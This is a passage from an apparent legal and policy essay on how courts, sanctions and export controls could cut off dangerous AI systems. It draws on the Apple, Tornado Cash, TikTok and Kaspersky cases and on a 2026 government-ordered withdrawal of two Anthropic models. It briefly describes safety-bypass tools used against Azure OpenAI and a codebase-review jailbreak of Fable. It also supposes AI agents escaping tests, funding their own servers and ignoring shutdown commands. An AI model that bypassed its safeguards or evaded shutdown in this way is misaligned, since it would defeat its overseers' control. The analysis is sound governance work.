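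The main precedent is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI had a court's permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones that it suspected an illegal gambling business was using. The telephone company refused to provide the lines the FBI needed to do this discreetly. The Supreme Court held that a judge could order the company to help. It considered how closely the company was connected to the matter (the suspects were using its lines), how heavy a burden the order imposed (the company would be paid and already used such recording devices itself), and whether the FBI needed the help (it had no other practical way to record the numbers).

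Under this test, a cloud company would have difficulty resisting an order to disconnect a dangerous program. The program is running on its machines, it routinely disconnects customers, and often nobody else can disconnect the program without entering the building. A developer whose published model is running on somebody else's hardware has a much better case for refusing, because it is further from the harm and might have to invent a way to stop the model.

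The 2016 Apple dispute left open whether a court can order a company to create new software. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of an attacker's iPhone without the phone erasing its data. The government argued that the request concerned one phone and that Apple was large enough to do the work easily. Apple replied that the All Writs Act did not allow a court to make it create software that weakened its own security, and that the same tool would endanger other customers. In a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock a phone, partly because Congress had considered giving the government such a power and had not done so.

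The FBI then got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and dropped its request, so no appeals court ruled on the question. An order to use an existing off switch is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than an order to build one. This gives regulators a good reason to require AI developers to build the switch before an emergency.

### The Azure OpenAI case

A US court has already ordered a cutoff in a case about an AI service. In December 2024 Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unnamed people over the abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. It accused them of breaking hacking, copyright and federal racketeering laws, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*.

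The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, collected customers' login credentials that had leaked onto the public internet, used them to enter AI accounts, and built tools to get around the models' safety restrictions. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* alleges that the resulting images included sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented. A judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme, according to court filings made public on 10 January 2025 (listed in Law360, 2024). Microsoft also had a code repository taken down from GitHub, a site for sharing software.

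Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the company later identified four developers of the tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

The order cut people off from a website that helped them misuse an AI model, but left the model running for legitimate customers. Microsoft hosted the model and could block stolen credentials without a court order, so it needed the court mainly to act against infrastructure that other companies controlled. The case is good evidence that existing law can deal with people who abuse a hosted model. It is much weaker evidence that the law can deal with an AI system that acts without anyone directing it, because Microsoft was always looking for human defendants and eventually found some.

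### When there is no person behind the program

US law does not treat software as a person, so nobody can sue it. A John Doe complaint does not name the defendant but still assumes that one exists. This may not matter at the start of an emergency. If an attack is coming from a rented server, the victim can reasonably allege that unknown people are behind it, and a judge who sees evidence of serious harm will probably sign a restraining order. The case becomes harder if investigators later discover that the AI agent's owner is dead, or that the agent escaped from a test and nobody has directed it since.

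The victim could then sue the developer, the company that deployed the agent, or the host. Any of these could obey a court order, but the victim would need a legal claim against the one it sued. A developer that released an agent carelessly might be liable for negligence. A host that rented out a server in good faith might have done nothing wrong, but its position would probably be harder to defend if it refused to act after the victim told it about the attack.

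The hacking law fits such a case badly. The offence in the PlugX affidavit requires someone to "knowingly" transmit a program or command and "intentionally" cause damage. Two related offences in the same subsection require no intent to cause damage, but they do require intentional access to a computer without permission. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during security tests, their developers had meant to run the tests, but not necessarily to enter those systems. A court might attribute the agent's actions to the company that ran it. It might also find that the company was reckless or negligent but did not commit the crime that a seizure warrant would require.

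Property is easier to find than a defendant. Servers, domains, account records and copies of a model's weights could all count as property under Rule 41, and civil forfeiture might also be available. But both warrants and forfeiture require a link to a crime. Here too, prosecutors may be in a stronger position when they know less. Probable cause does not require a crime to be more likely than not, so an agent who sees an attack and cannot rule out a human attacker may well have enough for a warrant. Proof that no human was involved would weaken the case for another warrant. But if someone had stolen the model's weights or paid for its servers with stolen cards, prosecutors could rely on that earlier crime.

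The five-district rule for remote-search warrants also has a limit. It covers computers that hackers have damaged, such as victims' machines infected with malware, but an AI agent that pays for cloud servers would be running on undamaged ones. The rule for hidden locations might apply if the agent concealed where it was, and the FBI could use an ordinary warrant for a server at a known address. Even with the right warrant, the FBI might not have a command that works. The Coreflood and PlugX malware accepted commands from whoever controlled their servers, but a capable AI agent could run without such a server and might ignore an instruction to delete itself, which would leave the FBI dependent on the hosting companies.

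Adding hacking to section 1345 would not have solved the problem of the missing defendant, because the section would still have applied only when "a person" was committing or about to commit an offence.

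## What can sanctions stop, and how quickly?

Sanctions don't require a defendant in court or proof of a crime. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash, a service that disguises where cryptocurrency came from, on its sanctions list. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts the same day, before any judge had reviewed the case. But the core of Tornado Cash kept running, and just over two years later a court held that the Treasury had no power to sanction that part.

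Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, usually called IEEPA.

### From an emergency to a blocked account

The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. Under the United States Code's *War and National Defense*, the threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States, and each new threat needs a new declaration. Presidents have not found these requirements difficult to meet. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 such emergencies by January 2024, 39 of them still in force. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. Congress can end an emergency only by a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

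The President may then block property, or forbid transactions involving it, if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in it and either the property or the person dealing with it is subject to US jurisdiction. Blocking freezes the property but does not change who owns it. The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* also allows blocking during an investigation, so officials can freeze property before they finish gathering evidence.

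The President signs an executive order describing who may be targeted, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control then adds specific people and companies to its sanctions list, a step called designation. As soon as a target is designated, Americans must freeze its property and stop supplying it with services, including banking, cloud accounts and access to AI models. The same applies to any company that is at least half owned by designated people, even if the company is not on the list.

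The Treasury normally gives no warning. The order against the Chinese messaging app WeChat, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2020), explains that people can move money instantly, so notice would make the measures useless. (The same order then gave everyone 45 days before the ban began.)

Providers usually obey on the same day because of the penalties. The civil maximum is twice the value of the transaction or $377,700, whichever is greater. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, set that figure in January 2025, and it still applies in 2026 because the government could not calculate an inflation adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*. A company can owe this even if it did not know its customer was on the list. Wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for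 individuals, up to 20 years in prison. But the Act protects anyone who complies in good faith from liability in court. Under US law, a provider therefore risks much less by cutting off too many customers than by cutting off too few.

Officials need more time than providers do because they have to assemble a file that would survive a lawsuit. This usually takes weeks or months, but in an emergency they could do it much faster, especially if a suitable executive order already existed.

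According to Brookings' *IEEPA and Its Limits*, a summary of a 2024 briefing for congressional staff, the Act binds US citizens, anyone in the United States, and US companies, including their branches. Sanctions generally do not bind the foreign subsidiaries of US companies directly, though a payment in dollars may pass through an American bank and so come under US jurisdiction. Sanctions might not formally cover a US cloud company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, but the subsidiary would struggle to serve a designated customer without help from its American parent.

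The Act is much weaker against domestic targets. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury designated several Islamic charities in the United States, arguing that foreigners had an interest in them. According to Peter Harrell, a former White House official who spoke at the briefing, courts held that the constitutional limits on searches and seizures applied, so the government needed some judicial process beforehand and a review afterwards. Presidents have rarely sanctioned Americans since. The Treasury could therefore freeze a foreign AI company's American accounts overnight, but it would probably have to go to a judge before freezing the accounts of a developer in the United States.

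### The cyber sanctions order

President Obama signed Executive Order 13694 in April 2015 to deal with serious computer attacks from abroad. It covers activity that originates outside the United States, or is directed from outside it, and that poses a significant threat to the country. The activity must also have a certain purpose or effect, such as disrupting a computer network or harming critical infrastructure. The words "or effect" would help in an AI emergency, because the Treasury would not have to show that anyone intended an AI agent to cause the disruption.

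Later presidents have changed the order several times. A January 2025 amendment added ransomware and break-ins to American computers as separate grounds for sanctions. In June 2025 President Trump limited the order to foreign persons, a change the White House described as a safeguard against its use on domestic political opponents.

The order would work well against a foreign company whose AI agent attacked American hospitals. It would also cover a foreign gang that stole a model from an American laboratory and set it loose. But if OpenAI or Anthropic lost control of a model during a test, the Treasury could not designate the company under this order, because it is American. If copies of that model then spread to servers abroad, the attacks might well come from outside the United States, but the Treasury would still need a foreign person to designate.

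IEEPA may be more useful for finding such a person. A January 2021 order under the same cyber emergency directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Commerce proposed rules three years later. With records of these checks, investigators could start from the name on an account instead of a string of numbers, provided the customer had not lied.

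### Why the TikTok and WeChat bans failed

IEEPA has never let the President regulate personal communications that do not transfer anything of value. In 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which also exempted "informational materials" such as films, publications and photographs. Congress widened this exemption in 1994 to cover information in any format or medium. The Act bars the President from regulating either category "directly or indirectly".

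On 6 August 2020, President Trump ordered bans on dealings with the owners of TikTok, a video app with more than 100 million American users, and WeChat, which had 19 million. The orders relied on an emergency declared the year before over foreign technology. On 18 September, the Commerce Department published a list of banned services for each app. App stores would have had to stop distributing TikTok on 27 September, and hosting companies, content delivery networks and internet carriers would have had to drop it on 12 November. The WeChat list covered the same services, plus payments through the app, and was to take effect on 20 September.

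None of these bans took effect. A federal judge in California blocked the WeChat ban just before it was due to begin, as WGBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020) reported. The judge ruled on free speech grounds, not under the Berman Amendment, because the users who sued had raised "serious questions going to the merits of the First Amendment claim", according to the order as quoted in IOL's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction halting Trump administration's ban of WeChat*.

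The Berman Amendment decided the TikTok cases. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to start. A judge in Pennsylvania then blocked all the bans in *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by TikTok users, and Nichols blocked the other bans on 7 December. The government argued that it was regulating only transactions between businesses, not stopping users from talking. Both judges rejected this argument, but for different reasons.

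In *Marland*, the judge looked at the effect of the ban. According to ASIL Insights (2021), the judge reasoned that the app would no longer work as a place to exchange informational materials, so it did not matter that the order nominally governed only businesses. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), Nichols looked instead at the government's purpose. He found two aims in the government's own documents, to keep Americans' data from China and to stop Chinese propaganda. Since the data included users' text, images and videos, both aims concerned communications, and banning TikTok's hosting indirectly controlled those communications.

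Nichols contrasted this with a 1991 case in which a businessman complained that restrictions on travel to Cuba kept him from buying posters there to import. He lost because the restrictions were meant to deprive Cuba of hard currency and only incidentally affected poster imports.

The difference between the two tests could matter a lot for AI, because chatbots produce text and images and their users send text back. If the government cut off a foreign AI agent to stop it breaking into hospitals, the order would probably survive under Nichols's test, as long as officials did not also object in writing to the agent's opinions. Under the *Marland* test, cutting off a popular foreign chatbot would be risky whatever the reason, because millions of people would lose a way to exchange information. An agent that nobody talks to would be easier to cut off under either test. The exemption might also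 cover a model's weights as information, although it excludes certain exports already controlled for national-security reasons.

The government appealed, but President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* in 2025.

### Kaspersky

Executive Order 13873 declared the 2019 emergency behind the TikTok order and is still the government's main tool against risky foreign technology. It lets Commerce forbid transactions in technology from suppliers that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce first used it to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it banned those of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software.

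Commerce announced the ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software on 20 June because it feared that Moscow could order the company to abuse the software's deep access to customers' computers. Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July and stop sending updates to American customers on 29 September, 101 days after the announcement. Commerce had opened the file in 2021, according to the case number. The day after the ban was announced, the Treasury sanctioned twelve of Kaspersky's executives, but not the company.

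Customers could legally keep using the software they had, although antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates. The delay gave them time to switch, and cutting off updates overnight would have exposed many of them to ordinary viruses. The deadline would need to be much shorter for a program that was carrying out an attack. The order does not require a period of 30 or 100 days, but the Kaspersky case suggests that Commerce is used to taking months or years to act rather than hours.

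Kaspersky began closing its American business instead of continuing to fight in court. It would have had more trouble than TikTok using the Berman Amendment, because people do not use antivirus software to share videos. The order would not help against an AI system built in California or France, because the supplier would have no link to a foreign adversary.

### Software that nobody owns

Tornado Cash pools many users' cryptocurrency and pays it out again, so outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. It does this with smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them money. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change or remove the most important ones. The Treasury said criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group.

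Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the unchangeable contracts were not property that the Treasury could block. Property, in the ordinary sense, is something a person can own and keep others from using. Nobody could keep anyone from using these contracts, so the North Koreans could still use them after the designation.

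The Treasury's regulations define property to include contracts and services, but the judges still ruled against the designation of Tornado Cash. They reasoned that a smart contract of this kind is not an agreement, because there is no other party to agree with, and is not in itself a service, because no person does any work when it runs. They accepted that leaving such software outside sanctions had real drawbacks, but said Congress would have to fix the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

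The precedent binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A district judge in Texas and another in Florida had earlier sided with the Treasury. At the Brookings briefing, Brad Brooks-Rubin, a former State Department sanctions adviser, said the case might be an outlier because judges usually defer to the executive on national security.

An AI agent is easier to sanction than Tornado Cash because whoever controls the computers it runs on can stop it from using them. The server, the hosting account and the weights of a private model are property in the ordinary sense. Published weights are more like Tornado Cash's smart contracts, although the model's developer usually keeps some rights in the weights under copyright or a licence.

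The requirement of a foreign interest may be a bigger problem than the definition of property. Suppose an AI agent's American owner has died and the agent is still paying for servers in Virginia. There is property involved, but no foreigner has an obvious interest in it. If the agent moved to a hosting company in another country, that company's interest in its own machines might be enough, and the government could forbid Americans to deal with the company. This would be harsh on a company that might not know it was hosting the agent.

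The Treasury's best answer to *Van Loon* is to sanction people and cryptocurrency addresses instead of software. It has listed such addresses since 2018, when it designated two Iranians who had exchanged ransom payments on behalf of hackers. After the Tornado Cash designation, Circle, which issues a digital coin worth one dollar, froze about $75,000 held at the listed addresses. In 2023 the Treasury designated Roman Semenov, one of Tornado Cash's founders. Officials could also sanction people who rented servers for a dangerous AI agent, opened accounts in its name or turned its coins into cash.

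Sanctions would hurt an agent that depended on human helpers or large companies. They would do less against one that could create new wallets, which takes a fraction of a second and costs nothing. The sanctions list also treats each address as belonging to a designated person, so a wallet with nobody behind it does not fit the list well. As with warrants, acting early may help, since the Treasury could plausibly name an unidentified foreign group while the evidence still pointed to one. Even then, sanctions would mostly make it harder for the agent to pay next month's bills.

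### How far the statute stretches

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes it riskier for a president to read IEEPA more broadly in an AI emergency. In 2025 President Trump used the Act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, relying on the power to "regulate" importation. The Court ruled six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Congress had listed nine things a president could do, and none of them raised revenue.

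The ruling does little to weaken ordinary sanctions and may even strengthen them. The majority described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as the Act's purpose, and said the powers could be used to sanction foreign actors or to control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That presumably includes an American AI company with customers abroad, so an order to stop serving a particular foreign customer would probably be lawful.

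More ambitious orders are harder to predict. Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear authority from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. He refused to make an exception for emergencies and quoted an older warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that this part of the opinion is not binding, because only two other justices joined it. Three others reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs.

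If a president ordered every American company to shut down a widely used domestic model, the government could point to the Act's power to "direct and compel" the use of property, and to the many foreigners who have paid for accounts. Opponents would reply that no president had ever used the Act this way, that the threat came mainly from inside the country, and that the foreign interest was a pretext. The opponents would probably have the stronger argument on these facts. The government's position would be much better if foreign hackers had stolen the model or if foreign copies were doing the damage.

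Before the ruling, LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* listed IEEPA among the more promising existing laws for overseeing advanced AI, but said that a full licensing system for AI models would need new legislation. That view seems more clearly correct since the ruling. Using an emergency law to stop a particular foreign transaction for a few days would be much easier to defend than using it to run a permanent domestic licensing system.

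### The International Criminal Court

Companies often do more than sanctions require. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions named Khan, not the court.

In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Khan lost access in both accounts, but it is unclear whether Microsoft cut it off or the court did so to protect everyone else's service. Either way, an American order about one person disrupted the work of an institution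 in the Netherlands.

Judges whom the United States later sanctioned had similar trouble. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that American companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled a booking for a hotel in France. Some non-American banks also stopped dealing with sanctioned officials, although US law did not directly bind them. They may have feared losing access to dollars, or decided that keeping one customer did not justify the cost of legal advice.

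Companies' excess caution about sanctions would make them work faster in an AI emergency. If the Treasury designated a company running a dangerous agent, hosts and payment firms around the world might drop it before finding out whether they had to. But they might also drop hospitals that work with the company, its suppliers, and customers with no connection to the agent. Repeated use can also weaken American sanctions, because customers that leave American providers are harder to reach. In late 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

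### European sanctions

The European Union can also freeze assets and forbid services, but all 27 member governments have to agree first. A single government can block or delay a decision, and Hungary has repeatedly delayed sanctions on Russia. The main economic sanctions on Russia lapse unless the governments renew them every six months.

When governments do agree, they can act quickly. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days later the president of the European Commission announced a ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and it took effect on 2 March. The ban forbade anyone to broadcast the outlets' content or help distribute it, and expressly covered internet providers and video platforms. A US president would have had great difficulty doing this under IEEPA because of the Berman Amendment, which has no equivalent in EU law. The EU's General Court upheld the ban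 in July 2022 after weighing it against freedom of expression. Enforcing the ban was harder than adopting it. The regulation did not list web addresses, so internet providers had to decide which sites to block, and copies of the banned sites appeared at new addresses.

The 27 governments had a working ban six days after the invasion, which is fast, but they already knew who was responsible. Sanctions over computer attacks take longer. The EU has had a separate regime for these attacks since 2019 and first used it in July 2020, partly against people it held responsible for the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. Like the American order, the regime is aimed at threats from outside, but its test is easier to meet because an attack counts as external if it used infrastructure outside the EU. Almost any AI system spreading across the internet would meet that test. The governments would still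 need a person, company or other body to put on the sanctions list.

EU sanctions bind people and companies in the EU, EU citizens and EU-registered companies anywhere, and business done at least partly in the EU. By their terms, they do not bind an American company serving an Indian customer in India, but Microsoft cut off such a customer in July 2025.

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of it. The EU put Nayara on its sanctions list on 18 July. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Nayara complained that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that it had paid for its licences in full. The EU rules could have applied to any European subsidiary or employee involved in the service, which may be why Microsoft was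 cautious.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the service within about two days, before the court had ruled.

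## How did the United States take two public AI models offline in one evening?

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer in the world less than five hours after the US Commerce Department sent it a letter restricting access by foreigners. Microsoft, by comparison, took four days to cut off Nayara after the EU sanctioned that company. The Commerce Department's letter relied on export-control law, which is mainly meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from reaching the wrong countries. Lawyers still disagree about whether that law covers people who use an AI model over the internet.

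### From a jailbreak to a shutdown

Anthropic released both models, Fable and Mythos, on Tuesday 9 June. Both are built on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

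Researchers at Amazon then found a way to jailbreak Fable, bypassing its filters to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing, so it might have had contractual options, but it called government officials on Thursday evening instead. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

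Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. The models stayed online past the deadline. The demand apparently had no legal force, but the letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. did. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable, roughly a day after Amazon's first call.

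The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to the models to any foreign person in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order a shutdown, and US citizens and permanent residents could have gone on using the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian on a work visa in Texas counts as a foreign person. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone.

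The government seems to have wanted the models taken offline. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that this would have to happen. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Commerce probably could not have ordered a domestic shutdown directly under the same law, since an American using Fable in Ohio is not exporting anything. The order had that effect only because Anthropic could not distinguish its customers by nationality. A company that had verified its customers' nationalities could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans.

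The cutoff also affected people nobody suspected of wrongdoing. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable.

### The letter and the law behind it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a rule or adds an item to a public list, and anyone who wants to export the item must then apply for a licence.

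An is-informed letter is much quicker. BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something, and the requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

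Very few people have to approve such a letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not need their formal approval. S&P Global (2026) reported that the departments did not review this one. No judge has to approve such a letter either. Unlike a temporary restraining order, this letter had no expiry date. It applied until Commerce replaced or revoked it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, and breaking it could lead to criminal or civil penalties.

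The letter covered people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineering firm that shows a controlled design to a French employee in Boston has exported the design to France under the rule.

Commerce cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or be put to a "military-intelligence" use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

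The first provision fits the order badly because it concerns the intelligence services of particular countries, but Commerce applied it to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The second provision is broader, but Commerce had never used it against a commercial AI model.

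The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia through sanctions under IEEPA. But it has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, and the Berman Amendment would be an obstacle to using sanctions instead.

### Is using a model an export?

The answer depends partly on what the Commerce Department thinks is leaving the country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

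The weights are the strongest candidate, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights; they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. A control on the weights alone would affect some of Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might even have locked out researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

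The government could argue instead that the answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released it to the user. However, the letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and Commerce did not identify the controlled items it had in mind. Most answers from a general-purpose chatbot have nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein argues that to justify blocking all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate out the dangerous ones, which was in dispute.

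The government could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a rival. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. If users can extract a model's abilities through ordinary access, Commerce could argue that giving them access amounts to releasing the technology.

BIS's own past positions support opponents of the order. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as a service rather than an export, as long as the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

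*Harvard Law Review* also compares a chatbot's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The *Review* argues that if this possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers one either.

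I find this comparison persuasive for ordinary users but less so for large AI laboratories, because distillation is already a real risk. But that risk comes from customers who send enormous numbers of queries, so it would support limits on heavy foreign use much better than a ban on a single developer in Toronto.

Congress has also acted as if existing law did not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill was still pending in the Senate when the letter went out. The government would have to explain why so many members voted to give it this power if it already had it, though courts can be wary of drawing conclusions from bills that have not become law.

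A court nearly had to decide the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company building legal software on Fable, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers worked remotely from Canada, so they were among the people the letter targeted. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company asked the judge to cancel the order. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law and that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. It also cited the informational-materials exemption that had helped TikTok.

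Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers. There was therefore no ruling. The opponents probably have a better argument than Commerce about remote access, but this made no difference that evening because Anthropic obeyed the order while publicly disagreeing with it.

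### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The administration says Anthropic left it little choice. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. Nolan also cites a news report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the technique. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said they never raised this suspicion with the company. Kessler later denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said the government had assessed the risks itself.

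Anthropic gave its account that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known.

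Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many security specialists took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. The researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. More than 100 specialists and executives signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration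 to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). They argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the ban could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

Anthropic has much better evidence than the government about the reported technique, although it ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government has not published its own tests. But a harmless first example does not prove that the filters were safe. Officials could reasonably have worried that a similar trick would unlock more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of attack. The government's decision to order a worldwide cutoff based on verbal evidence, in a letter that did not explain the danger, is harder to defend.

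### The terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. According to the official, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, found its changes inadequate and asked for more changes. Anthropic reports that researchers from the center considered both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. These accounts can both be true, but the emergency looks less urgent if the old safeguards were that strong.

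Mythos had fewer filters than Fable but came back first, presumably because the government could choose who got it. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access to Mythos. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable to the public the next day.

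By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick's letter linked the end of the restrictions to such commitments, including one to look for security risks and fix them.

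It is unclear whether anyone could enforce these promises in court. Commerce may not need to, because it could send another letter. On 2 June, President Trump had set up a voluntary process for companies to share new models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use it. OpenAI had already limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Within a day of the 12 June letter, one person had told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

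### Why it was so fast

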